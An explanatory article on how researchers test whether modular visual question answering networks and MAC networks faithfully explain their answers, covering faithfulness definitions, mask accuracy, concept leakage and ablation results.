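# Do modular visual question answering networks explain their answers faithfully, and how is this tested?

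## Modular question answering and what makes an explanation faithful

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering ordinary-language questions about images. For example, given a photograph of a street with a red truck and the question "What color is the truck?", the system should answer "red". *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the open-ended form of the task, partly with visually impaired users in mind, and released a dataset of about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and 10 million answers.

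A typical system of that period turned the image into one list of numbers and the question into another, merged the two and chose an answer from a fixed set. It left nothing a person could inspect to see why the answer was "red". Module networks, which appeared in the same year, answer each question by stringing together small neural networks called modules, with names such as "find" and "count". Most modules pass on a map of the image that a person can inspect. The list of operations is called the program, or layout. The program, the maps and any other intermediate results form the system's trace, which researchers have offered as an explanation of the answer. This makes sense only if the trace describes the computation that produced the answer.

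Three other datasets recur in this literature. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) contains 100,000 rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders and about a million generated questions, each with the program that answers it. *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) has 22 million generated questions, also with programs, about 113,000 real photographs. NLVR2, from *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs* (Suhr, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), has 107,292 examples in which a system must judge whether a human-written sentence is true of a pair of photographs.

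The makers of these datasets worried about guessing. CLEVR is named after Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching him. Systems can similarly use statistical regularities in a dataset to guess answers. In the original VQA dataset, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), "2" is the right answer to 39% of the questions that begin with "How many". Even on GQA, which Hudson and Manning balanced to make guessing less effective, a network without access to the image got 42.1% right, compared with 54.1% for strong systems of the day and 89.3% for people. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence about how a system reached it.

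### How the original module network works

Most of the maps in these traces are attention maps. Yang, He and colleagues (2015), in *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering*, give a plain version of the mechanism. They divide the image into a grid of 14 by 14, or 196, regions, and a convolutional network turns each region i into a vector vᵢ. A small network compares each region with the question and produces a score sᵢ. The softmax function then converts the scores to weights:

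pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The weights are positive and add up to one. The next step receives the weighted sum Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ, so a region with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. The weights form a heat map when laid over the photograph.

Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018) note in *Transparency by Design* that normalising a map prevents a later step from counting objects by adding up the weights. If the image contains one car, a perfect map gives it a weight of one. If it contains two, each gets a half, so the total is one however many cars there are.

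The original module network, described in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015), uses an off-the-shelf grammatical parser to find how the words in a question depend on each other. Hand-written rules then keep the part connected to the question word and drop articles and similar words. The earlier question about the truck becomes color(truck), and a question that asks whether any circle is next to a square becomes is(circle, next-to(square)). The network leaves its maps unnormalised, which makes them usable for counting.

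More rules turn this expression into a layout. There are five types of module, and the type fixes what a module takes in and what it passes on:

- An attend module takes the image and returns a map. The intended output of attend[dog] is high where there are dogs and low elsewhere.
- A re-attend module takes one map and returns another; re-attend[above] should shift the high values upward.
- A combine module merges two maps, so that combine[and] should keep the regions that are high in both.
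- A classify module takes the image and a map and returns a probability for each possible answer, for instance each color.
- A measure module does the same from a map alone, which suits questions about existence and number.

The innermost words of the expression become attend modules, and the words in between become re-attend or combine modules. The outermost word becomes a measure module for yes/no questions and a classify module for all others. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", two attend modules produce one map marking the red shapes and another marking the circles. Then re-attend[above] shifts the circle map upward, combine[and] intersects it with the red map, and measure[is] checks whether anything is left.

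The modules are meant to work this way, but the training data consist only of questions, images and answers, with no maps of where the dogs are. For each example, the system assembles the network, computes a probability for the correct answer, and adjusts the weights of every module in the chain to raise it. Andreas and colleagues call the module names "a notational convenience", since a cat detector does not start out detecting cats in particular. They expect the modules to acquire their meaning through reuse. The same attend[dog] weights serve in "Where is the dog?" and "What color is the dog?", and a module used to answer many different questions about dogs should end up marking dogs.

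The module network answered 90.6% of questions correctly on SHAPES, a small set of yes/no questions about colored shapes created to test the approach, against 65.3% for a conventional network. In the paper's example, the maps look as the module names suggest.

Real photographs were harder, and here the modules supply only part of the final answer. A second network, an LSTM that reads only the question, makes its own prediction, and the system takes a weighted geometric average of the two. The maps in a trace therefore show only one of the two contributions to an answer, which matters for anyone who wants to use the trace as an explanation. Andreas and colleagues added the LSTM partly to get grammar right ("kite" or "kites") and partly to make sensible guesses when the image is poor, since a bear is more likely to be brown than green. On the VQA test-dev set, the modules alone scored 42.7%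 and the combination scored 54.8%. A question-only LSTM from earlier work had scored 48.8%, so a network with no access to the image did better than the modules by themselves.

### Learned layouts and the claim of interpretability

Later versions replaced the hand-written layout rules with learning. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering*, used reinforcement learning to train a layout predictor, which still chose among a few candidates from a parser. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, used a recurrent network to generate the whole layout, one module at a time. Their system, N2NMN, first imitates expert layouts and then explores alternatives, guided by the error on the final answer. Its CLEVR accuracy was 83.7% with both stages and 69.0% without the imitation stage. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017),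 in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, trained a program generator on 18,000 of CLEVR's roughly 700,000 training programs and, after further training on answers alone, reached 95.4% accuracy.

In all of this, the extra supervision applies to the program. A network can have the correct program for every question while its modules are still trained only on the final answer, since nothing corrects the output of individual steps.

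Hu and colleagues call such networks interpretable because "one can explicitly see the underlying reasoning procedure". Being able to see a layout and a series of maps is an advantage over a single opaque network, for instance in debugging, but their claim is only about what the network displays. Johnson and colleagues went further and wrote that "the individual modules do in fact perform their intended functions". Their modules exchange stacks of 128 feature maps, which nobody can read directly, so they visualized the gradient, which shows how strongly the answer scores respond to each part of the final feature map. In the examples they show, swapping a single module (purple for blue, or left for right) changed both the answer and the highlighted objects.

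The swaps are decent evidence that the choice of module affects the answer, but much weaker evidence about what each module computes, because the answer would also change if the work were spread over several modules. The pictures are also problematic for intermediate steps. Their gradients are computed backward from the answer, so the picture for one module can depend on later modules. Mascharka and colleagues found that one module's picture changed when they replaced a later module that identifies color with one that identifies size.

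There was also an early hint in N2NMN that a module's output may not match its name. Each module draws on a weighted mixture of the words in the question rather than a fixed word. In one CLEVR example, a find module meant to locate a metallic red thing also gave weight to the word "right", which belongs to the next step. Hu and colleagues present this as a strength, because the next module will look to the right of the object, so the find module can concentrate on the left half of the image. That may help the search, but the module's map then shows something other than "the metallic red things", and a reader who relies on the module's name will misread it.

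### Plausible and faithful explanations

The standard terms for this problem come from natural language processing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which earlier work had often treated as the same property. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its decision.

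An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. If developers train a text generator on explanations that people wrote and attach it to a classifier, the output will sound like what a person would say, but nothing ensures that it reflects the classifier's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as potentially the worst case. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and assumes that the explanation describes how the model made the prediction.

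Several of their recommendations apply to module networks. They say that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing, however transparent the architecture looks. They also advise against using human judgement to test faithfulness, because people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful. If they already understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. They reject human-provided correct labels as a test too, because these labels show what the model ought to do, and a good explanation must also cover the cases in which the model goes wrong.

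They also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it leaves something out, and for some inputs it will not match the model. Anyone who looks for a counterexample will eventually find one, so if one is enough to fail a method, every method will fail, useful or not. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose at hand. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) is one later paper that adopts this view, in its case for verbal descriptions of a model's internal states.

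The field still has no agreed scale for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that uses the same definition, calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the measures they examine are sufficiency, which is whether the highlighted part of the input supports the prediction on its own, and comprehensiveness, which is whether the prediction suffers when that part is removed. These measures can also disagree on images. For example, if a photograph shows three dogs and the question is "Is there a dog?", an explanation might highlight one of them. It passes on sufficiency because that dog alone is enough for a "yes", but fails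 on comprehensiveness because the answer is still "yes" when that dog is removed. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general requirement leaves choices open, and that an evaluator has to say what a given explanation is supposed to claim about the model.

A module network's trace is always accurate in one sense, because the modules in the program did run in that order and the maps are the numbers they passed along. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) discuss this case in a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. They note that the graph of modules describes the computation precisely, yet Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, call it unfaithful when a module behaves differently from its name. Jacovi and Goldberg attribute this to the expectations people attach to a word like "find",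 which the causal chain inside the network may not match.

This also answers, at least partly, the objection to human labels. A module's name is an English word, and only human annotation can settle whether the module's output fits that name. But checking outputs against human annotation covers just one of the things a reader infers from a trace.

### Three dogs, two of them black

It helps to assess three properties separately. Step correctness means that a step's output is what its label says it should be, judged against human annotation. Causal use means that changing that output changes the answer in the way the trace implies. Visual grounding means that the answer depends on the image regions relevant to the question.

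The program count(filter[black](find[dogs])) answers the question "How many black dogs are there?" Subramanian and colleagues use it to explain why modules can fail to behave as intended. In their networks, each candidate box in the image gets its own probability between 0 and 1, with no normalisation, and the simplest count module adds up the probabilities. For a photograph of three dogs, in the order black, black, white, find should return (1, 1, 1), filter should return (1, 1, 0), and count should return 2.

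Now suppose that find returns (1, 1, 0), so it has already done the filter's job. The filter passes the two boxes on unchanged, and the count is again 2. The answer is right, but the trace is wrong because a reader would conclude that the network had detected two dogs in the picture. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls an explanation behaviorally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if it matches the model step by step. A person who carried out the program by hand would also arrive at 2, so on this image the program is behaviorally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

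Training on answers alone cannot correct this. Both runs end in 2, so they have the same loss and training does not favor either. Reusing modules across questions helps somewhat, because if find[dogs] always returned only black dogs, the answer to "How many dogs are there?" would be wrong. This safeguard is fairly strong in the 2015 design, where attend[dog] has no access to the rest of the question. It is weaker where a module's input contains information about the other words, as in N2NMN's mixtures or in modern text encoders, which blend context into every word. There, find can return black dogs when the question contains "black" and all dogs when it does not, and every answer is still correct. Subramanian and colleagues found this kind of merging in trained networks.

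Not every wrong map has this cause. If one black dog lies in deep shadow and find misses it, find returns (1, 0, 1), filter returns (1, 0, 0), and the answer is 1. The find step is wrong here too, but the trace accurately shows that the network answered 1 because it failed to detect a dog. A low score for step correctness can therefore reflect either weak detection or a label that misdescribes what a module does, and it takes many images to tell which. If find misses dogs of every color, that suggests weak detection, but if it misses white dogs whenever the question mentions black ones, that suggests the find and filter steps have merged.

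Testing the other two properties requires interventions. The five imaginary networks in the table all answer 2 for the original photograph. The table also gives their answers after an edit to either the filter's map or the photograph.

| Network | find marks | filter marks | Answer after erasing one marked region from the filter's map | Answer after removing one black dog from the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
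| Works as labelled | all three dogs | the two black dogs | 1 | 1 |
| Merged steps | the two black dogs | the two black dogs | 1 | 1 |
| Guess from the question | all three dogs | the two black dogs | 2 | 2 |
| Side route | all three dogs | the two black dogs | 2 | 1 |
| Fixed spots | two fixed patches | the same two patches | 1 | 2 |

The guessing network has flawless maps but does not use them. It answers 2 because "2" is a likely answer to questions that begin "How many". This is plausible because the original module network averages its modules' output with that of a question-only predictor. In the side-route network, the part that produces the answer counts the black dogs directly in the image, so its answer is visually grounded but does not depend on the maps. Mascharka and colleagues warn that this can happen in designs where attention is optional, since a network can learn not to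 use the attended region. The network with fixed spots depends on its maps, but those maps are unrelated to the photograph.

The merged network gives the same answers as the sound one in both columns, so these two edits would not reveal its fault. Adding the white dog to find's output by hand might. According to the trace, the filter should then remove the white dog and the answer should stay at 2, but if the filter no longer removes anything, the answer rises to 3. Whether a test of causal use detects a fault therefore depends on which edit the experimenter makes. The test must also check that the answer responds as the labels imply, not just that it changes.

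That last condition also guards against what Jacovi and Goldberg call a Trojan explanation. They studied text classifiers in which one component selects words and another decides based on the selection. The selector can make the decision itself and encode it in the *pattern* of selected positions, regardless of what the words mean. When they trained a separate classifier on the pattern alone, it predicted the decisions of one such system on four-way news classification 41.4% of the time, where chance is 25%. As they acknowledge, this shows that the information is present but not whether the deciding component uses it. A module network could similarly encode the number 2 in the brightness of a faint patch in the corner of a map. Changing the patch would then change the answer, which a reader of the program would not expect.

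On a single photograph, almost any combination of the three properties is possible. Over many photographs, two of them are harder to separate. A find module that marks the right boxes in thousands of varied scenes almost certainly depends on what is in them, even if it sometimes relies on leashes and lawns more than on dogs. But the maps can be accurate over many photographs without the answer depending on them. When the loss depends only on the answer, a network that can bypass its own maps is not penalized for doing so.

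## Transparency by Design: modules that pass only attention masks

One way to deal with a possible bypass is to leave it out of the architecture. Mascharka and colleagues attempted this in 2018 with the Transparency by Design network (TbD). They started from Johnson and colleagues' system, PG+EE, named after its program generator and execution engine. PG+EE reached 96.9% accuracy on CLEVR with all the training programs, but its modules pass on 25,088 numbers at every step, in feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. TbD keeps the program generator and the list of operations but replaces the modules. Every step that locates something now passes on a single mask of 14 by 14 cells, or 196 numbers.

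The masks also replace PG+EE's gradient pictures. Mascharka and colleagues consider those pictures reasonable only near the end of a program, because later modules can alter the picture of an earlier step. A TbD mask is computed before any later module runs, and the next module receives exactly the values that the reader sees.

### The seven modules

ResNet-101, a standard image-recognition network, and a small convolutional block turn the image into 128 features per grid cell. Most modules receive these same features along with the mask from the previous step, so long programs do not lose information about the image.

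| Module | Takes | Returns | Intended operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | image features, one mask | mask | keep the objects with a given property, such as metal |
| Relate | image features, one mask | mask | mark the area left of, right of, in front of or behind an object |
| Same | image features, one mask | mask | mark the other objects that share a property with this one |
| And | two masks | mask | keep what both masks mark |
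| Or | two masks | mask | keep what either mask marks |
| Query | image features, one mask | 128 feature maps | extract a property, a count or whether anything is there |
| Compare | two Query outputs | 128 feature maps | determine whether the two match |

To answer "What color is the cylinder behind the small rubber cube?", three Attention modules, for "small", "rubber" and "cube", first narrow the mask to one object. Relate[behind] marks everything behind that object, Attention[cylinder] finds the cylinder in that area, and Query[color] extracts its color. A classifier then turns the output of Query into a word.

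An Attention module computes a new mask m′ from the old mask m and the image features F:

m′ = σ(g(m ⊙ F)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here ⊙ means that the module multiplies all 128 features of a cell by that cell's mask value. The first module in a chain receives a mask of ones. g has three convolutional layers, the last of which reduces 128 channels to one, and the sigmoid σ maps each cell's value to between 0 and 1.

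The sigmoid computes each cell's value separately, whereas a softmax makes the values in all cells add up to a fixed total, which affects counting as described earlier. A common scale also matters for And and Or, which involve no learning. In each cell, And takes the smaller of two mask values and Or takes the larger. Under a softmax, a lone sphere would get a weight of 1 and each of five cubes would get 0.2, so "spheres or cubes" would produce one bright object and five faint ones.

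Relate and Same need information from the whole image. Relate uses dilated convolutions, which sample cells at widening intervals, so an object at the far left can affect the mask at the far right. Same finds the cell with the highest attention in its input mask and multiplies that cell's features with those of every cell to find matches. It also receives the input mask separately because it has to learn to leave out the original object, which CLEVR does not count as having the same color as itself.

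The end of the program is less transparent because Query and Compare return stacks of feature maps, much as in PG+EE. Mascharka and colleagues reasonably argue that an operation like "what shape" has no region of the image to highlight, but Query also does the counting. For "How many metal cylinders are there?", the trace shows which cylinders the network found but not how it arrived at a number.

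### Accurate answers from inaccurate masks

To test whether the masks marked the right objects, Mascharka and colleagues generated 1,000 CLEVR images with 10,000 questions. The generator records where each object is, so they could check whether the center of mass of each attended region fell on an object that the module should have marked. Precision is the share of attended regions that did, and recall is the share of correct objects that the masks hit.

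| Version of TbD | Precision | Recall | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.41 | 0.86 | 98.7% |
| With L1 penalty | 0.90 | 0.92 | 98.5% |
| With L1 penalty and 28 × 28 masks | 0.98 | 0.99 | 99.1% |

The original version answered almost every question correctly, but its attention masks had a precision of only 0.41. Most of the errors were faint patches on empty background, and precision on foreground objects alone was 0.95. A Query module finds no object in these patches and can ignore them, so they did not harm the answers, and training on answers gave the network no signal to remove them. The L1 penalty discouraged them by adding the mask values to the loss with a tiny weight (2.5 × 10⁻⁷). Precision more than doubled, while accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

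The masks also showed that a 14 by 14 grid was too coarse for objects that stand close together. In one example, the network had to identify an object in the narrow space between two others. It marked the area only roughly and answered "sphere", but with a 28 by 28 grid it correctly answered "cylinder".

Answer accuracy barely constrains the quality of the masks. Across the three versions, precision rose from 0.41 to 0.98, while accuracy varied by no more than 0.6 points and was lowest for the middle version. Checking whether the steps are correct therefore requires measuring them directly. The penalty worked here because the masks included too much, but it contains no information about where the objects are, so it would not correct a module that marks the wrong object in a way that helps the answer.

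The metric is also limited to the Attention modules; the evidence for Relate and Same consists of example pictures. It does not measure how far a region extends or how bright it is. CLEVR's plain rendered objects are also very easy to locate. Subramanian and colleagues later scored module outputs on real photographs.

### Cubes in unfamiliar colors

CoGenT is a version of CLEVR for testing generalization. In Condition A, every cube is gray, blue, brown or yellow, and every cylinder is red, green, purple or cyan. In Condition B, the two shapes swap colors. After training on A alone, TbD answered 98.8% of questions correctly on A and 75.4% on B, only slightly better than PG+EE's 73.7% on B.

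Mascharka and colleagues traced most of this loss to shape. The probability of identifying an object's shape correctly was 0.90 for the familiar combinations and 0.22 for the new ones, whereas for color it fell only from 0.91 to 0.84. Random guessing among the three shapes would be right about a third of the time, so the network was probably using color as a sign of shape. This is supported by an example image in which Attention[cube] marked the gray and blue cubes but missed a cyan cube and put some weight on a brown cylinder. Attention[brown] correctly marked both a brown sphere and the brown cylinder.

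Johnson and colleagues had already explained that this can happen because nothing in training pushes a network to learn that "red" refers to color rather than shape if it never encounters a red cube. In Condition A, a module that detects cubes and a module that detects cubes in four particular colors return the same masks, so people could not tell them apart even by annotating every mask perfectly. Step correctness therefore always depends on the set of images, and a label that fits a module on one set may misdescribe it on another.

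To remedy this, Mascharka and colleagues trained the network further on 3,000 images and 30,000 questions from Condition B, after which it scored 96.9% on A and 96.3% on B. After the same extra training, PG+EE reached 92.7% on B but fell to 76.1% on A. Mascharka and colleagues conclude that the extra training fixed the entanglement of shape with color. That is mostly right, but the probability of identifying a shape in its original colors fell from 0.90 to 0.77, so the gap between original and other colors narrowed partly because the network got worse on the original ones.

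### Whether the answer has to go through the masks

Mascharka and colleagues say that TbD's modules must use the region they attend to, and the multiplication m ⊙ F largely supports this claim. If a mask is close to zero everywhere except on one cube, Query[color] receives very little information about any other object. The modules also receive no question words, so they have little opportunity to guess the answer from the phrasing. It would be hard to use these modules to build two of the five imaginary networks in the previous section, the one that guesses from the question and the one with a side route.

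Features outside the mask can still affect the answer, however, because a sigmoid never quite reaches zero and a later layer with large weights can amplify whatever a faint mask lets through. The Same module compares features across the entire image without masking them, and it picks its reference object from a single cell of the mask. If someone edits the mask to mark two objects, only the brighter one supplies the features for the comparison, which a reader of the trace would not expect. Modules also receive fresh image features at every step, so they can do more than their names imply, as Attention[cube] did with color. The case that the answer causally depends on the masks rests on the architecture and on masks that look right, not on experiments that edit a mask and record what happens to the answer.

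The mask values themselves are another possible channel. The network passes on values like 0.83 and 0.97, and a later module may use the difference between them, even though a reader treats both as a yes to whether an object is metal.

### Information leakage

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in concept bottleneck models (CBMs). A CBM first predicts a list of human-named concepts from an image, such as "has a red wing", and then predicts the answer, such as the species of bird, from those concepts. Information leakage means that the predicted concepts carry information that the concepts themselves do not contain. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives a definition for the answer y, the yes-or-no concepts c and the predicted probabilities ĉ:

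leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. Leakage is zero if the exact probabilities add no information about the answer beyond that in the yes-or-no values.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed how easily it arises. Their task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits, and the only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They left all 4s and 5s out of the data, so both concepts were false for every image and useless for the task. A classifier that received only the two predicted probabilities was still right 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. Some digits look a little more like a 4 than others, and these small differences in probability preserve some of the data's rough structure. The concept predictor was not trained to help the classifier, since its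 training ended before the odd-or-even task began.

Joint training, which TbD also uses, adds such an incentive. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer depended on three independent concepts, but the model had room for only two. Predicting the answer from the true values of those two gives a score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect. The jointly trained model scored 0.999, so it had encoded the third concept in the values of the other two.

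*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) provides a closer parallel to masks. It examines L2X, a method in which one network selects the important pixels of an image and a second network, trained jointly with it, classifies the image from those pixels. With a single pixel per image, L2X identified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy. The selector had recognized the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position, much like the Trojan explanations in text classifiers. Jethani and colleagues then trained an independent classifier on random subsets of pixels, so it could not learn the code. Its accuracy on L2X's selections was 11.4%, roughly chance for ten digits.

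Anything this extreme is unlikely in TbD. L2X's selector has only one task, so it can compute the answer and encode it in its selection. Attention[metal] is used in questions about color, shape and number, and has no direct access to the type of question. High precision on the mask test is also evidence against codes in stray cells, but not against codes in the brightness of correctly marked objects.

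Milder leakage is harder to rule out. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) identify four main causes of leakage in CBMs: weak supervision of the concepts, a representation richer than the concept requires, a list of concepts that is incomplete for the task, and a final classifier too simple for the true relation between concepts and answer. The first two apply to TbD, whose masks are unsupervised and use continuous values for what is meant as a yes-or-no judgement. Incompleteness is not a problem on CLEVR, because its programs contain every operation needed for the answer. This isn't guaranteed for questions about photographs, and Parisini and colleagues found more leakage with incomplete concepts in 14 of the 15 kinds of model they compared. A TbD-style network for photographs would therefore probably be more prone to leakage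 than the one for CLEVR.

### Remedies and what they cost

The obvious way to reduce leakage is to round every value to yes or no. Parisini and colleagues measured leakage close to zero in CBMs that do this and train their two halves separately. A module network could do the equivalent by passing on a definite set of objects, as systems that execute a symbolic program do. Rounding the individual cells of a TbD mask would be less safe, because a mask has 196 or 784 cells, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a good deal about simple images.

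Another approach is to penalize the surplus information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that ordinary training requires each part of the representation to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. The paper adds a penalty on any other information about the image. In one test, the model had to predict an object's shape from concepts that reveal little about shape. The ordinary CBM was right 99.9% of the time, but accuracy fell to 24.9% under the strictest penalty, so nearly all of the original performance had come from leakage. On CUB, a set of bird photographs, accuracy fell only from 77.6% to 73.5%. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a milder effect from a loss term, which cut leakage about the answer by 30%.

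These penalties require concept labels, which TbD does not have for its masks. Jethani and colleagues avoid the need for labels by training the second network on random selections, so that it never adapts to the selector's code. Their method using this approach reached 93.8% accuracy on digits, and the independent classifier still reached 86.7% from the same selections. A similar change to TbD would be to train the Query modules on masks that the other modules did not produce.

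Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary whenever the list of concepts is incomplete, which in practice is nearly always. With only 22 concepts for CUB, a CBM without leakage identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unlabelled channels identified 73.3% and predicted the concepts about as well. He counts these channels, which bypass the concepts, as a form of leakage. TbD's repeated supply of image features resembles such a bypass, except that in most modules the mask filters the features. He argues that leakage can be benign if the model still responds properly when a person corrects its concepts, and he encourages this with a loss that measures the error after replacing all predicted concepts with the true ones.

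The argument is persuasive for accuracy, but corrections rarely replace everything at once. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, corrected 50 concepts on CUB one at a time, in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, the fully corrected model did slightly better on average than the uncorrected one, but in 91.2% of the sequences the model at some point did worse than with no correction. A further loss, which penalizes any single correction that increases the error, reduced this to 51.4% and cut the average worst-case harm, already small, by 92.6%.

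Verghese and colleagues attribute the harm to combinations that rarely occurred in training, in which a corrected concept appears alongside uncorrected ones and unlabelled channels. Correcting one mask in a module network could cause the same problem. If the network then gives a wrong answer, the reason may be that the next module does not perform the function it is named after, or only that it has never received such a clean mask.

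A low leakage score also doesn't prove that a model's concepts cause its answers. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four types of concept model and finds almost no leakage in one of them, ECBM, which scores 0.0017 against 0.0523 for an ordinary CBM. ECBM scores this low because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a test that should expose such a model. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains, so that the labels no longer match the images. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then fall to chance accuracy, while one that bypasses them can stay accurate. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage. This test can't be applied directly to TbD, because TbD's masks have no labels to shuffle.

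## The MAC network: attention maps as a record of reasoning

TbD still needs a program for every question and a separate module for each type of operation. The MAC (Memory, Attention and Composition) network, introduced in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018), needs neither. It repeats a single cell a fixed number of times, usually 12, and learns from questions, images and answers alone. At each step, the cell attends to part of the question and part of the image.

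A MAC trace is a sequence of paired attention maps, one over the words of the question and one over the image. The steps have no names, so a reader has to work out what each one does from the words it attends to. The word map therefore replaces a module's label, and the image map replaces its output.

### Inside the cell

Before the first step, a recurrent network processes the question in both directions. It produces a vector wₛ for each word s, which also reflects the surrounding words, and a vector q for the whole question. ResNet-101 and two convolutional layers turn the image into 196 vectors kⱼ, one for each region. The cell carries two vectors of 512 numbers from step to step. The control cᵢ represents the operation of step i, and the memory mᵢ holds the intermediate result.

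In the formulas below, capital letters are learned matrices, a and b are learned vectors, and square brackets join two vectors end to end. The formulas omit additive constants. The control unit comes first:

uᵢ = A[cᵢ₋₁, qᵢ]

αᵢₛ = softmaxₛ(a · (uᵢ ⊙ wₛ))

cᵢ = Σₛ αᵢₛ wₛ

Here qᵢ is the question vector after a transformation specific to step i, which allows different steps to concentrate on different words. The weights αᵢₛ are the word map, and the control is the weighted average of the word vectors. The read unit then does something similar with the image:

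gᵢⱼ = (B mᵢ₋₁) ⊙ (C kⱼ)

βᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(b · (cᵢ ⊙ D[gᵢⱼ, kⱼ]))

rᵢ = Σⱼ βᵢⱼ kⱼ

The term gᵢⱼ relates each region to the previous result, and kⱼ enters a second time so that the cell can also pick out regions unrelated to that result. The weights βᵢⱼ are the image map. Finally, the write unit combines what the read unit retrieved with the old memory:

mᵢ = E[rᵢ, mᵢ₋₁]

After the last step, a small classifier receives the final memory together with q and picks one of 28 answers.

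In one of Hudson and Manning's examples, a three-step network must find a purple cylinder that the question describes only by its position. The first step attends to the words "tiny blue block" and to the block itself. The second finds the sphere in front of the block, which requires both the new words and the memory of the block. The third moves from the sphere to the cylinder.

The control unit receives nothing from the image or the memory, so the word maps for a given question are the same for every image. They amount to a plan that the network fixes before it processes the image. Selvakumar, Ramamoorthy and colleagues (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Interpretability in Natural Language Question Answering*, adapted MAC to questions about short stories and also gave the control unit the previous memory. They report that performance dropped steeply without this input.

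### Accuracy and ablations

MAC answered 98.9% of CLEVR questions correctly. The best earlier system, FiLM, reached 97.7%, so MAC more than halved the error rate. It also came within a fraction of a percentage point of TbD without using any programs. Hudson and Manning also retrained the network with various parts removed or replaced, both on all of CLEVR and on a tenth of it.

| Version of MAC | Accuracy, all training data | Accuracy, 10% of the data |
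|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.9% | 84.5% |
| Control not built from the question's words | 95.3% | 63.2% |
| Whole question as control | 80.7% | 65.0% |
| Retrieved information replaces the old memory | 98.2% | 84.5% |
| Final classifier without the question | 97.8% | 64.7% |

Without attention to words, a cell has to process the whole question at once, and accuracy falls by 18 points. A control vector that changes from step to step but isn't an average of word vectors performs much better, though it learns about six times more slowly and performs poorly when data are scarce. Hudson and Manning conclude that word attention acts as regularization, because it restricts each step to operations that the question's words can express.

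This finding shows that networks with word attention learn to answer more accurately, but not that a particular word map describes what a particular step did. The 95.3% accuracy also shows that a network can answer most CLEVR questions without word maps.

### What the maps leave out

The word maps don't show all the information a step receives. Each wₛ comes from a network that processes the entire question, so a step that attends only to "cube" may also receive information about "metal" or "left of". When Hudson and Manning replaced these vectors with plain word vectors, which carry no context, accuracy was 98.3% on the full data and 61.4% on a tenth of it, so the context evidently matters.

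The 196 weights in an image map show where the retrieved vector came from, but not which of its 512 numbers the later steps use. MAC's memory also mixes in everything retrieved earlier, so a region that received attention in step 2 can determine the answer in step 12 without appearing in any map in between.

The ablations suggest that MAC needs little of this freedom. In the version where the retrieved vector replaces the old memory, earlier steps can affect the answer only by steering the later maps, and the classifier receives nothing from the image except the average of its features weighted by the last map. This version still scored 98.2%. In *On transfer learning using a MAC model variant*, Marois, Jayram and colleagues (2018) also dropped the old memory from the write unit and made other simplifications, and accuracy fell from 96.2% to 95.3% in their own runs. A network with a more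 legible trace was therefore possible with a small loss of accuracy.

The maps are particularly uninformative for counting questions. MAC normalizes its image weights with a softmax, so they always sum to one, however many objects are marked. If a map marks three identical spheres equally, the retrieved vector is their average, which is much the same as the vector for a single sphere. Yet MAC answered 97.1% of counting questions correctly. The number must come from something else, perhaps from several successive steps or from region vectors containing information about their neighbors. Hudson and Manning noticed that the network tends to undercount when objects hide one another, and suggest that it may perform a kind of "continuous" counting.

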